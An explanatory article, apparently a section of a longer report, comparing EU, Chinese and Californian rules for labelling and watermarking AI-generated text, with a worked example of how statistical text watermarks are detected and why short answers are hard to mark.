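Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must visibly label it, unless a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance or an editor has taken responsibility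 for it. Purely personal use is exempt. According to the European Commission, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The Commission published its interpretation, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), less than two weeks before the law took effect. A voluntary code of practice supplies the technical detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that committed to the section for providers.

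Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, reports that text in a PDF, Word or HTML file needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the code requires only the watermark, and only for text longer than 200 tokens.

A common kind of text watermark works through the choice of words. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the software slightly favours tokens from one of them. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens g among all n tokens and compares the result with the half that chance would produce:

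z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 60 percent, a text of 200 tokens has a z of 2.8, which about one in 430 unmarked texts would reach by chance. The four-sentence museum answer has about 40 tokens, so its z is only 1.3, and one in ten unmarked texts would score as high. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably. The code does not require a watermark on the museum answer.

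A longer answer would carry the watermark throughout, whether a sentence came from a web page, the user's message or the model's training, because the pattern depends on the key and not on the source. Readers may not even be able to check for the watermark. According to Orrick, providers may for now restrict detectors for chat text to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and authorities. The firm also says that telling people they are talking to an AI is meant to help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Source marks have the same purpose, but the notice the law requires applies equally to every sentence.

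The part of the code closest to source marks is an optional measure meant to promote richer information about where content comes from. Under the measure, as quoted by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories are encouraged to consider standards for information about origin "across workflows, where technically feasible". The wording refers to the origin of the AI content, such as which tools produced and edited it. A developer could use the same metadata to store labels like "museum page", but the code neither requires nor recommends this.

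The EU rules also require marks on only some of the text that a person and an AI write together. Correcting grammar and spelling counts as standard editing and needs no mark. Summaries need one, and so does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The tidy sentence an AI made from the traveller's note "museum closed tues so lets go weds" would probably be exempt.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content require more visible marking. A provider of a chatbot or writing tool has to place a notice at the beginning, the end or another suitable point in the text, or beside it in the interface. Files also need hidden metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. One notice covers the whole text, so it could appear above the museum answer without any reference to the museum's page.

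California's AI Transparency Act takes the narrowest approach. Since 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible disclosure, and offer a free detection tool. A legal commentary on LexBlog notes that the law's definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but that legislators removed the word from the duties.

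The law originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold and took effect immediately on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment also rewrote the rules on detection and provenance data. The analyses that conclude the law does not cover text predate these changes, so chatbot developers should check the new wording before relying on them.

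The California law does not require source marks, although it uses the word "provenance". In the original text, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act* reproduces, "system provenance data" means information about the type of device, system or service that generated the content, or about the content's authenticity. For the sentence about the convent, that could mean the name of the chatbot, but not the guidebook or web page from which the model may have learned the story.
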